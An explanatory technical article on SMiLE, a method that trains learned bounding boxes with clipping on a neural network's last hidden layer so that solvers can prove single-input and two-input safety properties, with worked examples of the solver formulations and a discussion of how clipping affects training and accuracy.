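# Learned bounding boxes in a network's latent space: making safety properties checkable, and what it costs in accuracy

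## What is to be proved about a network, and why the proof is hard

Safe Machine Learning via Embedded Overapproximation (SMiLE) is a method for building and training neural networks so that a solver can prove a chosen property of the finished network for every possible input. Matteo Francobaldi, Michele Lombardi and Andrea Lodi developed it between 2024 and 2026. The method adds two small models that set a lower and an upper limit on each of an ordinary network's last internal values. The proof uses these limits in place of the network's full computation. SMiLE belongs to neural network verification, a field that tries to prove statements about networks, much as computer scientists have long done for programs.

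### What a network computes

A neural network is a function *f* from a list of numbers to a list of numbers. It might take the brightness of each pixel in an image and return a score for each digit, or take an applicant's income and debts and return a credit score. It computes in layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, adds a constant, and usually passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. The most common is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) starts with the very small network *f*(x) = max(0, 2x + 1). Larger networks repeat this pattern thousands or millions of times, and training adjusts the weights and constants step by step to reduce the error on a set of examples.

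The network can be split into a backbone and a head. The backbone, written *h*, consists of all layers except the last. It turns an input x into a vector of numbers z = *h*(x), called the embedding, and the space in which embeddings live is the latent space. Nearly everything that makes a network hard to reason about is in the backbone. The head, written *g*, is the last layer. It is affine, which means that it only multiplies by constants and adds. With a two-number embedding, for example, it might be *g*(z) = 2z₁ − z₂ + 3. The whole network is *f*(x) = *g*(*h*(x)). The same split works for classifiers if we take the output to be the raw scores that the network computes before it converts them into probabilities.

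### Properties as implications

Nobody can prove that a network recognises cats correctly, because nobody can say in mathematics what a picture of a cat is. As Albarghouthi points out, one can still state narrower things that the network should or should not do. Much of the field writes them as implications:

for every x in the domain X: if Q(x) holds, then R(*f*(x)) holds.

Q specifies the inputs a property covers, and R is the condition the output must meet for those inputs. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) examines networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. In one of its properties, Q covers inputs where an intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away and much slower than one's own aircraft, and R requires the network's score for the advice "clear of conflict" to be at most 1500.

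Everyday requirements fit the same form. A forecast of electricity demand should lie between zero and some maximum u, so Q is true of every input and R is 0 ≤ *f*(x) ≤ u. A program that suggests drugs should never suggest two that are dangerous together. If the output holds a 1 for each suggested drug and a 0 for the others, R is *f*(x)ᵢ + *f*(x)ⱼ ≤ 1 for the forbidden pair i and j. A credit score should not fall when income rises, so *f*(x′) ≤ *f*(x″) if applicants x′ and x″ differ only in income and x″ earns more.

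Only a pair of applicants can break the rule about income, so it is a two-input property (called "relational" in the literature), one that compares the outputs for two inputs. The limit on the forecast is a single-input property ("trace"), which constrains the output for each input separately. *SMiLE* (Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi, 2025) puts the common two-input properties into one template: if every component of x′ − x″ lies within given limits, then *f*(x′) − *f*(x″) must lie within given limits too. With small limits on all components, the template expresses robustness, which means that small changes to the input cause only small changes to the output. If only protected features such as race or gender may differ, it expresses a form of fairness, and with an ordering on one feature it expresses the income rule.

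Properties can also be local or global. A local property concerns given data points, for example that no slight alteration of a particular photograph changes the predicted class. A global property covers the whole input domain, including inputs unlike anything in the data. A regulator or an engineer would usually want a global property, but it can be too strict. Francobaldi (2026) notes in *SMILE*, his doctoral dissertation at Bologna, that a classifier can keep its answer under small changes around every input only if it always gives the same answer, because otherwise some inputs must lie right next to the border between two classes. A global limit on how fast a numerical output may change avoids this problem.

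Francobaldi lists requirements that the implication does not capture, including physical laws written as differential equations, fairness defined by averages over groups of people, privacy, and explainability.

### Why tests do not settle the matter

A test set is finite and the domain is not. Suppose a forecast stays near 1 for all x between 0 and 1, and suppose that training happens to leave this term in the network:

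10,000 · [max(0, x − 0.5) − 2 max(0, x − 0.501) + max(0, x − 0.502)]

A network with three ReLUs can be zero everywhere except between 0.5 and 0.502, where it climbs to 10 and drops back. A tester who draws a thousand inputs at random will miss the spike about one time in seven. If the network has ten input variables and the spike is equally narrow in each, the tester will practically never hit it. Francobaldi argues that even clean, plentiful data and training that finds the best possible weights would give only a statistical assurance about the region the data covers, and none outside it.

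A proof has to show that there is no counterexample, meaning an input (or pair of inputs) for which Q holds and R fails. In a ReLU network, each ReLU is either on and returns its input, or off and returns zero. Once we fix which ReLUs are on, the network is a single affine function and is easy to search for a counterexample. We can search the whole network exactly by checking every on/off pattern, but n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ patterns.

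Three standard types of optimisation problem come up in this work. A linear program maximises or minimises a linear expression under linear inequalities, and solvers can handle it in polynomial time. The search under one fixed pattern is a linear program when Q and R consist of linear inequalities. A mixed-integer program restricts some variables to whole numbers. A 0-or-1 variable can then record whether a ReLU is on, so the solver can take all patterns as one problem, though it may run for a very long time. A quadratic program keeps the linear inequalities but minimises a squared quantity. *SMLE* (Francobaldi and Lombardi, 2025) uses one to find the smallest change of weights that repairs a violation.

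Could a cleverer search avoid the explosion? Katz and colleagues give a reason to doubt it. They show that any problem of the type 3-SAT can be rewritten as a question about a ReLU network. In 3-SAT one has a list of clauses, each offering three alternatives ("A, or not B, or C"), and asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. Write true as 1 and false as 0. A single ReLU then evaluates a clause with alternatives q₁, q₂ and q₃:

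y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

Each clause's result equals 1 if at least one of its alternatives is true and 0 if none is. "Not B" enters as 1 − B. The last layer adds up the results for all m clauses, and the sum can reach m exactly when the clauses have a solution. The proof must also restrict the inputs to 0 or 1, because a network's inputs may take any value in between. The expression that Katz and colleagues print for this purpose does not rule out the middle values, because it stays within its permitted range for every input from 0 to 1. One can fix this by adding x − max(0, 2x − 1) as a further output and requiring it to be zero, since between 0 and 1 it is zero only at the two ends.

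The search for a counterexample is therefore NP-hard. A fast method that always worked would also solve 3-SAT and every other problem in the class NP, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, however, and some networks can be verified. Katz and colleagues' solver, Reluplex, skips many of the case distinctions, and it proved several properties of collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, for which the crude count of patterns is about 10⁹⁰. Verifiers have improved since 2017, but Francobaldi and Lombardi still judge that exact methods usually fail to scale to practical cases. A two-input property is even harder to check, because the solver has to handle two copies of the network at once.

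### Giving up exactness safely

One way around this difficulty is to accept a weaker test. A verifier is sound if every property it proves is in fact valid, and complete if it can prove every valid property. Exact search is both if it runs to completion. Testing the network, or attacking it with carefully chosen inputs, is unsound as a proof because it can miss violations that exist. A guarantee requires soundness, so the weaker test gives up completeness, usually by using an overapproximation, a set that contains everything the network can produce and usually more. If nothing in this set violates the property, the network cannot violate it, but if something does, the test is inconclusive.

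Interval arithmetic is the simplest way to compute such a set. Instead of a number, one sends a range through the calculation. Albarghouthi gives a case that shows both how it works and how it goes wrong, for a network that adds x to −x:

```
 x        lies in [0, 1]
−x        lies in [−1, 0]
 x + (−x) lies in [0 − 1, 1 + 0] = [−1, 1]
```

The true answer is always 0. The range [−1, 1] contains 0, so the calculation is sound, but the range is far too wide because the two original ranges don't encode that one number is the negative of the other.

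In a deep network this loss recurs at every layer. Suppose each layer rotates a square by 45 degrees, starting with the square whose coordinates both run from −1 to 1. After one rotation the square stands on its corner, and the smallest upright box around it runs from −√2 to √2 in each coordinate. Interval arithmetic keeps only this box, so the next layer rotates the box instead of the square, and the result needs a box from −2 to 2. After eight rotations the square is back where it began, but the computed box runs from −16 to 16. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this effect for random rotations and reflections in n dimensions. Each layer widens the computed box by a factor of about √(2n/π), although the smallest box around the true set widens by that factor only once. With n = 100 the factor is about 8, so after five layers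 the computed box is roughly 32,000 times its original width, while the smallest box around the true set is about 8 times its original width.

Intervals also widen in real layers, which do more than rotate. In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) trace this to a failure to account for cancellation. In a network of linear layers, the true range depends on the product of the weight matrices, in which positive and negative terms offset each other. Interval arithmetic removes the signs from each matrix before multiplying, so nothing cancels. In their small ReLU example, a property holds if a difference between scores stays below zero. The true maximum is −0.3, but the interval calculation gives 0.6, so the proof fails even though the network has the property. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021) reports that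 in an untrained network with a common weight initialization, one fully connected layer of size 32,768 widens the intervals by a factor of 45.25.

One can train a network so that its computed intervals stay narrow. Mao and colleagues find that training on interval bounds tightens them considerably, but leads to weights that lower the network's standard accuracy somewhat.

### Learning the box

SMiLE avoids the layer-by-layer calculation. Two small auxiliary models take the same input x as the backbone and predict a lower and an upper bound for each component of the embedding. These bounds define a box, *H*(x), and a clipping step moves any component outside its bounds to the nearest bound before the embedding reaches the head. Because the head only receives embeddings inside the box, a solver can ignore the backbone and check whether the head could turn any embedding in the box into a forbidden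 output. The difficulty of this check depends on the auxiliary models and the head, both of which the designer can keep simple. Like interval arithmetic, the check is sound and incomplete, but the width of the box is now learned rather than a by-product of the network's depth. The drawback is that the property must hold for everything in the box, including embeddings that the backbone never produces, and this restricts what the network can learn.

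Francobaldi and Lombardi (2024) released the first version of the method in September 2024 as *SMLE*, without the later "i" in the acronym, and presented it at the AAAI conference in 2025. It handled only single-input properties, namely linear inequalities on numerical predictions and labels that exclude each other. In November 2025, Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi extended it to global two-input properties in a paper for AAAI 2026. They kept the architecture almost unchanged but rebuilt the training procedure, because the original proved "entirely inadequate" to the new task even with straightforward adaptations. Francobaldi's 2026 dissertation brings both versions together and describes where they apply. The method works with any backbone that takes a fixed-size input, which covers ordinary feedforward, convolutional and recurrent networks. It does not yet cover transformers, the architecture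 behind today's large language models.

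## Building a network with learned bounds on its embedding

A designer can turn almost any network into a SMiLE network without changing its layers. The designer inserts the two auxiliary models, *l* and *u*, and the clipping step between the backbone *h* and the head *g*.

### From input to output

If the embedding z = *h*(x) has n components, the auxiliary models return n lower bounds *l*(x) and n upper bounds *u*(x), which define the box

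*H*(x) = [*l*₁(x), *u*₁(x)] × … × [*l*ₙ(x), *u*ₙ(x)].

The network then clips each component separately:

clip(z; l, u) = max(l, min(u, z))

The inner minimum brings anything above u down to u, and the outer maximum lifts anything below l up to l. The head receives the result, so the whole network is

*f*(x) = *g*(clip(*h*(x); *l*(x), *u*(x))).

For example, a network might take a single input t between 0 and 1. Its backbone returns the embedding (t, t), its auxiliary models return constants that give the box [0, 1] × [0, 1], and its head computes y = 2z₁ − z₂ + 0.5. Every embedding lies in the box, so clipping changes nothing and the network computes y = 2t − t + 0.5 = t + 0.5.

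Clipping matters when an embedding falls outside. Suppose that a different backbone returned (1.3, 0.4) for some input:

```
first component:   max(0, min(1, 1.3)) = 1
second component:  max(0, min(1, 0.4)) = 0.4
```

The head then receives (1, 0.4) and returns 2.1. From the original embedding it would have returned 2.7.

### What clipping adds to a prediction

The auxiliary models are ordinary trained models and can be wrong. Without clipping, a single wrong bound would invalidate any proof that relied on it. Over the box in the example, the head's output is at most 2.5, which it reaches at (1, 0). A proof that the output never exceeds 2.5 would be false for an unclipped network that can produce (1.3, 0.4), because that embedding gives 2.7. To save the proof, we would have to show that *h*(x) stays within its bounds for every x. That is again a question about the whole backbone, and it is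 as hard as the one we wanted to avoid. (Some other methods record a box from data and watch for inputs that leave it.)

With clipping, the bounds hold for every input, even if the auxiliary models are untrained, because the minimum and maximum force the embedding to stay within them. A bad prediction lowers accuracy, since clipping discards part of what the backbone computed, but it does not affect the guarantee. Francobaldi makes the auxiliary models trainable to limit this loss of accuracy. Ideally, they learn bounds that enclose the embedding while the backbone learns to keep the embedding inside those bounds.

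The guarantee covers only the network that includes the clipping step, so an engineer who removed the auxiliary models after training to save time would lose it. Keeping them makes the network slower. In one of their benchmarks, Francobaldi and Lombardi measured roughly twice the running time of an ordinary network.

Clipping does not introduce a new kind of function. Two ReLUs per component are enough to express it:

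clip(z; l, u) = l + max(0, u − l − max(0, u − z))

A ReLU network with linear or ReLU auxiliary models is therefore still a ReLU network, so an exact check can cover the whole network, including the clipping step.

### Constant, linear and ReLU bounds

Francobaldi and Lombardi require only that the auxiliary models be much simpler than the backbone and differentiable, so that training can adjust them. The form of these models largely determines how hard the solver's problem is.

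Constant bounds are the simplest choice because the designer trains only 2n numbers and the box is the same for every input. If the property is a single linear inequality on the output, the designer can check it without a solver. This works because an affine function reaches its maximum over a box at a corner, and the sign of each weight determines which end of each interval to use.

The drawback is that a constant box is the same for every input. If even one input satisfies Q, the check requires R over the entire box, so a network that passes must satisfy R everywhere, even where the property does not require it. This does no harm if Q is true of every input, as with a forecast that must always stay below some maximum. It is severely restrictive for two-input properties, because the solver can choose both embeddings anywhere in the same box, and a limit on how far two outputs may differ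 becomes a limit on the network's entire range. For example, if a small change in input may move the output by at most 0.1, a network with a constant box can pass only if its output varies by at most 0.1 over the whole domain.

A linear auxiliary model computes each bound as a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, so the box can move and change its width as x changes. The conditions *l*ᵢ(x) ≤ zᵢ ≤ *u*ᵢ(x) are then linear inequalities in x and z. If Q and R also consist of linear inequalities, the solver can search for violations of R with one linear program per inequality in R. Francobaldi and Lombardi point out that the check then takes polynomial time, though this assumes that no lower bound ever exceeds its upper bound.

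A small ReLU network can produce bounds that bend, which helps when the right box follows a curve. Each ReLU in an auxiliary model adds a 0-or-1 variable to the solver's problem, and a property involving two inputs doubles the number. The two auxiliary models in Francobaldi's monotonicity benchmark have 32 ReLUs each, so they add 128 variables for two inputs. The backbone has 160 ReLUs and would add 320, so the saving is moderate. It would grow with a larger backbone, because the auxiliary models would still add 128.

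His experiments use all three forms:

| Task | Property | Auxiliary models | Embedding components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic functions | If the input lies in one region, the output lies in another | Linear | 4 to 32 |
| Time-series forecasts | Consecutive predicted values stay close together | Constant | 32 |
| Labelling with several tags | Certain tags never appear together | Constant | 28 to 41 |
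| Wavy one-dimensional curves | The output does not fall as the input rises (with a small tolerance) | 32 ReLUs, then linear | 8 |
| Handwritten digits, zero or not | Small changes to the image change the score only slightly | Linear | 8 |
| Reoffending, law school admission, crime rates | Changing only the race feature changes the output only slightly | 4 ReLUs, then linear | 8 |

The last three rows are two-input properties, and none uses constant bounds. Constant and linear bounds gave nearly the same accuracy on the single-input tasks where he compared them.

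The number of weights also depends on the size of the input. A digit image has 784 pixels, so each linear bound needs 784 weights and a constant. With eight components and two bounds each, the auxiliary models have 12,560 parameters to train, compared with 16 for a constant box. The solver can still handle these models with linear constraints, but Francobaldi notes that the solver's problem can become difficult when the input has many dimensions, even without the backbone.

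### Which layer to bound

SMiLE bounds the last hidden layer because everything after the box stays in the solver's problem. Only an affine head follows that layer, and it adds only linear equations. Bounding an earlier layer would leave at least one layer of ReLUs after the box, which would bring back their on/off choices.

One could also go to the other extreme and bound the output itself. Francobaldi and colleagues illustrate their method with a network of this kind, in which the embedding is a single number and the head returns it unchanged. With several outputs, however, a box in the latent space can express more. Suppose that a network predicts two values that may vary widely but must never differ by more than 0.1. If a box on the outputs lets both values range from 0 to 1, it contains the pair (0, 1), which breaks the rule. Now let the embedding range over [0, 1] × [0, 1] and use the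 head

y₁ = z₁
y₂ = z₁ + 0.1·z₂

The first output can still take any value from 0 to 1, but the difference between the two is 0.1·z₂, which never exceeds 0.1. Both outputs depend on z₁, so they move together. The forecasting property in the table is of this type. Constant bounds on an embedding therefore don't have to bound each output independently.

A designer can also add a layer specifically to bound it. In the digit benchmark, the backbone's last ReLU layer has 32 units, and a linear layer reduces these to the eight components of the embedding, so the solver needs bounds for eight components instead of 32. The clipping step separates this layer from the next linear layer. Without clipping, the extra layer would be pointless, because two linear layers in a row amount to one.

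A smaller embedding reduces the computation needed for the check, but it also passes less information to the head. How to choose its size is an open question. Francobaldi lists the dimension of the latent space among the choices that his experiments did not explore enough.

### Bypassing the box

Some single-input properties cover only part of the domain. Suppose that a controller must keep its output below 0.2 whenever a temperature exceeds 100 degrees. At lower temperatures, clipping can only reduce accuracy. Francobaldi therefore describes an optional selector, which evaluates Q(x) first and sends the input down one of two paths:

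*f*(x) = *g*(clip(*h*(x); *l*(x), *u*(x))) if Q(x) is true
*f*(x) = *g*′(*h*(x)) if Q(x) is false

The second head, *g*′, has its own weights and receives the unclipped embedding. The guarantee still holds because the property doesn't restrict the output when Q is false. The selector also removes the main weakness of constant bounds for such properties, since the network now has to satisfy R only where Q is true. However, the output may jump at 100 degrees because the two paths need not agree there.

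Francobaldi uses the selector only for the synthetic functions in the first row of the table. The forecasting and labelling properties apply to every input, so a selector would never choose the second path.

Two-input properties pose a more basic difficulty, because Q is then a condition on a pair, such as "these two applicants differ only in income, and the second earns more". A running network receives one applicant at a time and has no pair to test. It also cannot sort applicants in advance into those the rule covers and those it does not, because almost any applicant forms such a pair with an imaginary one who earns a little more. The same is true of robustness, where every input forms a pair with its close neighbours. In Francobaldi's more formal terms, Q divides the set of pairs and not the input space, so there is no region in which the network could safely skip the box.

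### How clipping affects training

Training adjusts each weight according to the gradient, which measures how the error would change if that weight changed slightly. A weight that has no influence on the output for a given example receives no gradient from that example. Clipping decides which weights have influence:

- If a component lies strictly between its bounds, its gradient goes to the backbone. The auxiliary models receive none.
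- If it lies above the upper bound, the gradient goes to the upper auxiliary model, because the clipped value is now *u*ᵢ(x).
- If it lies below the lower bound, the gradient goes to the lower auxiliary model.

For the embedding (1.3, 0.4), the output is 2*u*₁ − z₂ + 0.5. A small increase in the upper bound *u*₁ raises the output by twice as much, while a small change in z₁ has no effect. If the correct output were higher, training on this example would raise *u*₁, but the example would provide no gradient for the backbone's first component. Training could still adjust the second component, which was not clipped.

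Ordinary clipping blocks part of the gradient for some examples, but the backbone can still learn from the others. The problem is worse when the lower bound exceeds the upper one, which the auxiliary models alone don't prevent. If *l*₁ = 0.8 and *u*₁ = 0.6, the formula gives max(0.8, min(0.6, z₁)). The inner minimum can't exceed 0.6, so the result is 0.8 whatever the backbone computes, and the box is degenerate. For such a component, the gradient reaches only the lower auxiliary model, not the backbone or the upper auxiliary model.

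If all components flip for some input, the network's output there is *g*(*l*(x)), which does not depend on the backbone. If the lower model is linear, the network reduces to a linear function of the input there. Training on the prediction error does not specifically correct the flip, because it moves the lower bound in whichever direction improves the prediction, regardless of where the upper bound is.

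When Francobaldi and colleagues extended the method to two-input properties, they found that the usual ways of choosing initial weights tended to flip the bounds. Clipping then blocked most of the gradient, and training failed. A likely reason is that if both auxiliary models start with weights drawn independently from the same distribution, either one is equally likely to give the higher value. By a rough calculation, about half of the components will then be flipped for a typical input, and with eight components the chance that all are in the right order is about 1 in 256. Francobaldi explains that bounds can also flip later, because a training step that narrows the box where it is too wide may push the bounds past each other where it is already narrow. The two-input version counters both problems with a different pretraining step and a penalty on misplaced bounds.

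### Degenerate boxes in the solver

A flipped bound damages learning, and it could also make the proof wrong if the solver handled it incorrectly. Suppose we told the solver to look for a z₁ with 0.8 ≤ z₁ ≤ 0.6. No such number exists, so the solver would find no counterexample for this input. But the real network would still pass 0.8 to its head, and if that violated the property, the solver would have "proved" something false.

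Francobaldi and Lombardi avoid this by using the condition l ≤ z ≤ max(l, u). In an ordinary box this changes nothing, and in a degenerate one it leaves only z = l, which is exactly the value that clipping returns. The maximum is not a linear expression, so the solver needs one 0-or-1 variable pᵢ for each component. Francobaldi writes the condition as three inequalities, with M standing for a very large number:

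zᵢ ≥ *l*ᵢ(x)
zᵢ ≤ *l*ᵢ(x) + M(1 − pᵢ)
zᵢ ≤ *u*ᵢ(x) + M·pᵢ

When pᵢ = 0, the second inequality has no effect and zᵢ may lie anywhere between its bounds. When pᵢ = 1, the third has no effect and zᵢ must equal *l*ᵢ(x). If the bounds have flipped, so that *l*ᵢ(x) > *u*ᵢ(x), pᵢ = 0 would require zᵢ to be at least *l*ᵢ(x) and at most *u*ᵢ(x). This is impossible, so the solver must set pᵢ = 1.

Even linear auxiliary models therefore usually lead to a mixed-integer program, with one extra variable per component for each input in the property. One can avoid the extra variables by first showing that no lower bound ever exceeds its upper bound. For linear auxiliary models and a domain described by linear inequalities, this takes one small linear program per component, which maximises *l*ᵢ(x) − *u*ᵢ(x) over the domain. If no maximum is above zero, the simple condition is safe.

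Predicting a lower bound l and a width w, then using a ReLU to set u = l + max(0, w), rules out flipping but leaves the network's function unchanged, because the clipping formula already treats a flipped pair as a box of width zero. The gradient is still blocked whenever w is negative. Replacing the ReLU with an exponential would keep the width positive and let the gradient through, but a solver that works with linear constraints cannot represent an exponential exactly unless the width is constant. Francobaldi proposes describing the box by an angle and a magnitude, which might prevent degeneracy, but he leaves this to future work.

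## Checking a property against the boxes

Once a network has its boxes, a solver can search for a counterexample without looking at the backbone. For a single-input property, the exact question is whether some x satisfies Q(x) while *f*(x) breaks R. Francobaldi and Lombardi replace it with the relaxed check:

is there an x in X, and an embedding z in *H*(x), such that Q(x) holds and R(*g*(z)) fails?

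If the solver proves that no such pair exists, the property holds for the real network. If the network broke the property at some input x, then x and its clipped embedding would be such a pair, because the head receives the clipped embedding, which always lies in *H*(x).

If the solver finds a pair, the result is inconclusive, because the network may never produce that z from that x. An engineer can check by running the network on x. If *f*(x) breaks R, the violation is real. Otherwise, the counterexample is false, but the network might still break the property at some other input.

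### A false counterexample

The small network described earlier has one input t between 0 and 1, the embedding (t, t), the box [0, 1] × [0, 1] and the head y = 2z₁ − z₂ + 0.5. The property to check is that its output never exceeds 2. The network computes t + 0.5, so its output is at most 1.5 and the property holds.

The relaxed check still fails, because the box contains (1, 0), where the head returns 2.5. No input produces this embedding, since all the real embeddings lie on the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The embeddings that violate the limit form a triangle at that corner, which covers one sixteenth of the box and doesn't touch the diagonal. With this box, the check can prove y ≤ 2.5 but no stricter limit, even though y ≤ 1.5 holds for every input.

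### The corner rule

For an affine head with a single output, *g*(z) = a₁z₁ + … + aₙzₙ + c, the worst embedding in a box is simple to find. Each component can vary within its interval independently of the others, so we can choose each one separately. To maximise the output, we take the upper bound where the weight aᵢ is positive and the lower bound where it is negative. To minimise it, we do the reverse. In the example the weights are 2 and −1, so the maximum is at the upper bound of z₁ and the lower bound of z₂, which is the corner (1, 0).

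The same rule has a second form. If m is the midpoint of the box and rᵢ is half the width of the i-th interval, then

largest output = *g*(m) + |a₁|r₁ + … + |aₙ|rₙ.

The midpoint (0.5, 0.5) gives 1, and the remaining terms give (2 + 1) · 0.5 = 1.5, which again makes 2.5.

This form shows how much a narrower box would help. Suppose the auxiliary models returned t − w and t + w for both components. The midpoint would then be the true embedding, and the largest output for an input t would be t + 0.5 + 3w. Over all inputs this is at most 1.5 + 3w, so the check could prove y ≤ 2 if w ≤ 1/6, which would require a box at most a third as wide as the original.

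When a property limits a combination of outputs, we have to combine the weights before choosing the corner. For the earlier pair of forecasts, y₁ = z₁ and y₂ = z₁ + 0.1·z₂, the difference y₂ − y₁ has weights 0 and 0.1, so the rule gives a maximum of 0.1. If we bounded the two forecasts separately and then subtracted, we would get a looser bound of 1.1.

### Linear inequalities

Linear auxiliary models move the box as x changes, so the solver has to find the worst input as well as the worst corner. Suppose Q is a list of linear inequalities Ax ≤ b and R is a list Cy ≤ d. Leaving out details of the solver, the search is then:

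```
maximise    the sum over all rows k of  max(0, Cₖy − dₖ)
subject to  Ax ≤ b
            z ≥ l(x)
            z ≤ l(x) + M(1 − p)
            z ≤ u(x) + M·p
            y = g(z)
            each component of p is 0 or 1
```

The objective adds up the amounts by which the output exceeds its limits. If its maximum is zero, the property is proved. In the example the maximum is 0.5. Any positive value would make the check fail, but Francobaldi and Lombardi look for the largest one because their training method uses the counterexample to repair the head.

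The three inequalities on z handle flipped bounds by fixing zᵢ at the lower bound when pᵢ = 1. They work only if M is at least as large as the biggest gap between *l*ᵢ(x) and *u*ᵢ(x), in either direction. If the bounds flip to *l*₁ = 0.8 and *u*₁ = 0.6, then with M = 10, choosing p₁ = 1 correctly gives z₁ = 0.8. With M = 0.1, z₁ must be at least 0.8 but at most 0.7 if p₁ = 1, or at most 0.6 if p₁ = 0. No value satisfies either pair of limits, so the solver would skip this input and could miss a real violation there. An unnecessarily large M slows the search and magnifies the solver's rounding tolerances.

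If we check one inequality at a time, we can remove z from the problem. For a fixed x, the corner rule gives the worst value as

the sum of aᵢ*u*ᵢ(x) over positive weights + the sum of aᵢ*l*ᵢ(x) over negative weights + c.

The signs of the weights don't depend on x, so the same interval endpoints give the worst case for every input. If the auxiliary models are linear, the expression is linear in x, and the solver only has to maximise it over the inputs that satisfy Q. This is a linear program, which is why Francobaldi and Lombardi can claim that the check runs in polynomial time.

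Flipped bounds break the linearity for components with positive weights, because *u*ᵢ(x) becomes max(*l*ᵢ(x), *u*ᵢ(x)). Components with negative weights need no correction, because their worst value is *l*ᵢ(x) in either case. The maximum makes the problem NP-hard in the worst case, even though the auxiliary models are linear. For example, if *l*ᵢ(x) = −sᵢ(x) and *u*ᵢ(x) = sᵢ(x) for some linear expression sᵢ, the maximum is |sᵢ(x)|, and maximising a sum of absolute values of linear expressions over a box is known to be NP-hard. The polynomial-time claim therefore depends on first showing that the bounds cannot flip.

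### Labels that exclude each other

In multi-label classification, the network returns a score for each label and predicts the label if its score is at least zero. For a forbidden pair j and k, Francobaldi describes the search with 0-or-1 variables Iⱼ, Iₖ and Iⱼₖ:

```
maximise    Iⱼₖ · t
subject to  Q(x), z in H(x), y = g(z)
            M·Iⱼ − M ≤ yⱼ   and   M·Iₖ − M ≤ yₖ
            Iⱼₖ ≤ (Iⱼ + Iₖ) / 2
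            t ≤ yⱼ   and   t ≤ yₖ
```

Iⱼ can equal 1 only if the score yⱼ is at least zero, and Iⱼₖ can equal 1 only if the network predicts both labels. The number t is then at most the smaller of the two scores. Maximising t finds the case in which the network predicts the forbidden pair most firmly, because the network would no longer predict both labels if the smaller score fell below zero.

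The dissertation lists t among the 0-or-1 variables. This is probably a mistake, because the 2025 paper makes the corresponding variable continuous. Restricting t to 0 or 1 would make the check unsound. If both scores were 0.5, t could only be 0, and the objective would show no violation.

The corner rule does not work for this property because checking only the corners can miss a violation. Suppose the scores are yⱼ = z₁ − 0.4 and yₖ = 0.6 − z₁, with z₁ between 0 and 1. At z₁ = 0 the network predicts only label k, and at z₁ = 1 only label j. But at z₁ = 0.5 both scores are 0.1, so it predicts both labels, which violates the property.

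A linear program handles this case without 0-or-1 variables. For one pair, the solver maximises t subject to t ≤ yⱼ and t ≤ yₖ, and if the maximum is negative, the two labels can never appear together. The published formulation uses integer variables to search all pairs at once. Francobaldi uses constant boxes for his datasets, which have 6 to 14 labels and therefore at most 91 pairs, so one could check each pair separately in polynomial time.

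More generally, the search needs integer variables only if something in it is not linear or if the engineer wants to cover several kinds of violation in one problem. For the two types of property described so far, the situation is:

| Auxiliary models | Can the bounds flip? | What remains to be solved |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | One can see this from the numbers | The corner rule for each inequality, or one linear program for each forbidden pair |
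| Linear | No | One linear program for each inequality or pair |
| Linear | Possibly | A mixed-integer program with up to one 0-or-1 variable per component |
| Small ReLU networks | Either way | A mixed-integer program with a further 0-or-1 variable for each ReLU |

Yes-or-no inputs, such as whether an applicant has a previous conviction, also add integer variables. Francobaldi and colleagues include these variables in their formulation because the solver might otherwise return an applicant with a value between yes and no, such as 0.5.

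### Two inputs and two boxes

A counterexample to a two-input property consists of two inputs x′ and x″ with an embedding for each. The solver may choose z′ anywhere in *H*(x′) and z″ anywhere in *H*(x″), independently of each other. Suppose the property limits the difference between the outputs to the range from ε₁ to ε₂ whenever the difference between the inputs lies between δ₁ and δ₂. Francobaldi and colleagues then solve:

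```
maximise    γ
subject to  δ₁ ≤ x′ − x″ ≤ δ₂
            z′ in H(x′)   and   z″ in H(x″)
            y′ = g(z′)    and   y″ = g(z″)
            γ ≤ (y′ − y″) − ε₂ + M·b
            γ ≤ ε₁ − (y′ − y″) + M(1 − b)
            b is 0 or 1,  γ > 0
```

The variable b selects which limit to break. When b = 0, γ measures how far the difference rises above ε₂, and when b = 1, γ measures how far the difference falls below ε₁. If the solver proves that no positive γ is possible, the property holds.

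Choosing the embeddings independently makes the check much more pessimistic. Suppose our small network's output must change by no more than 0.2 when t changes by at most 0.1. The network computes t + 0.5, so its output actually changes by at most 0.1. But with the constant box, the solver can choose the embedding (1, 0) for one input and (0, 1) for the other. The head then returns 2.5 and −0.5, a difference of 3.

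The solver can do this even when the two inputs are identical. A real network gives the same output for the same input, but the relaxed check doesn't require the two embeddings to agree. For two copies of one input x, the corner rule puts the largest difference at

|a₁|(*u*₁(x) − *l*₁(x)) + … + |aₙ|(*u*ₙ(x) − *l*ₙ(x)),

provided the bounds are in the right order. A robustness property can pass only if this sum stays within the permitted change at every x, so it limits the width of the box everywhere.

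Boxes that follow the input help here too, but they must be much narrower than for the limit y ≤ 2. With bounds t − w and t + w, the largest difference between the outputs for two inputs 0.1 apart is 0.1 + 6w, so w must be at most 1/60 to stay within 0.2, compared with 1/6 for the earlier limit. This is because the width counts twice, once for each box, and the property leaves less room between the true behaviour and the limit.

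This search can take a long time. Francobaldi and colleagues point out that training can use any counterexample, not only the worst, although proving that none exists requires a complete search. They therefore give the solver a short time limit and stop as soon as it finds a counterexample or proves that there is none. If time runs out first, they double the limit and let the solver continue, up to a fixed maximum.

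A search that runs out of time can still prove a slightly weaker property. While it runs, a mixed-integer solver maintains an upper limit on the best value it could still find. If the solver stops with an upper limit of 0.03 on γ, the network may break the property, but by no more than 0.03.

### Relaxed and exact checks compared

To measure how much time the relaxed check saves, Francobaldi compared three checks on a synthetic task with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two outputs, (x₁ + x₂)³ and (x₁ + x₂)⁴. The embedding had eight components. The smallest backbone was a single linear layer, the medium one had 11 ReLUs and the largest had 72. The auxiliary models were either linear or contained three ReLUs each. He trained the networks without enforcing any property and then tested them against ten properties made of linear inequalities.

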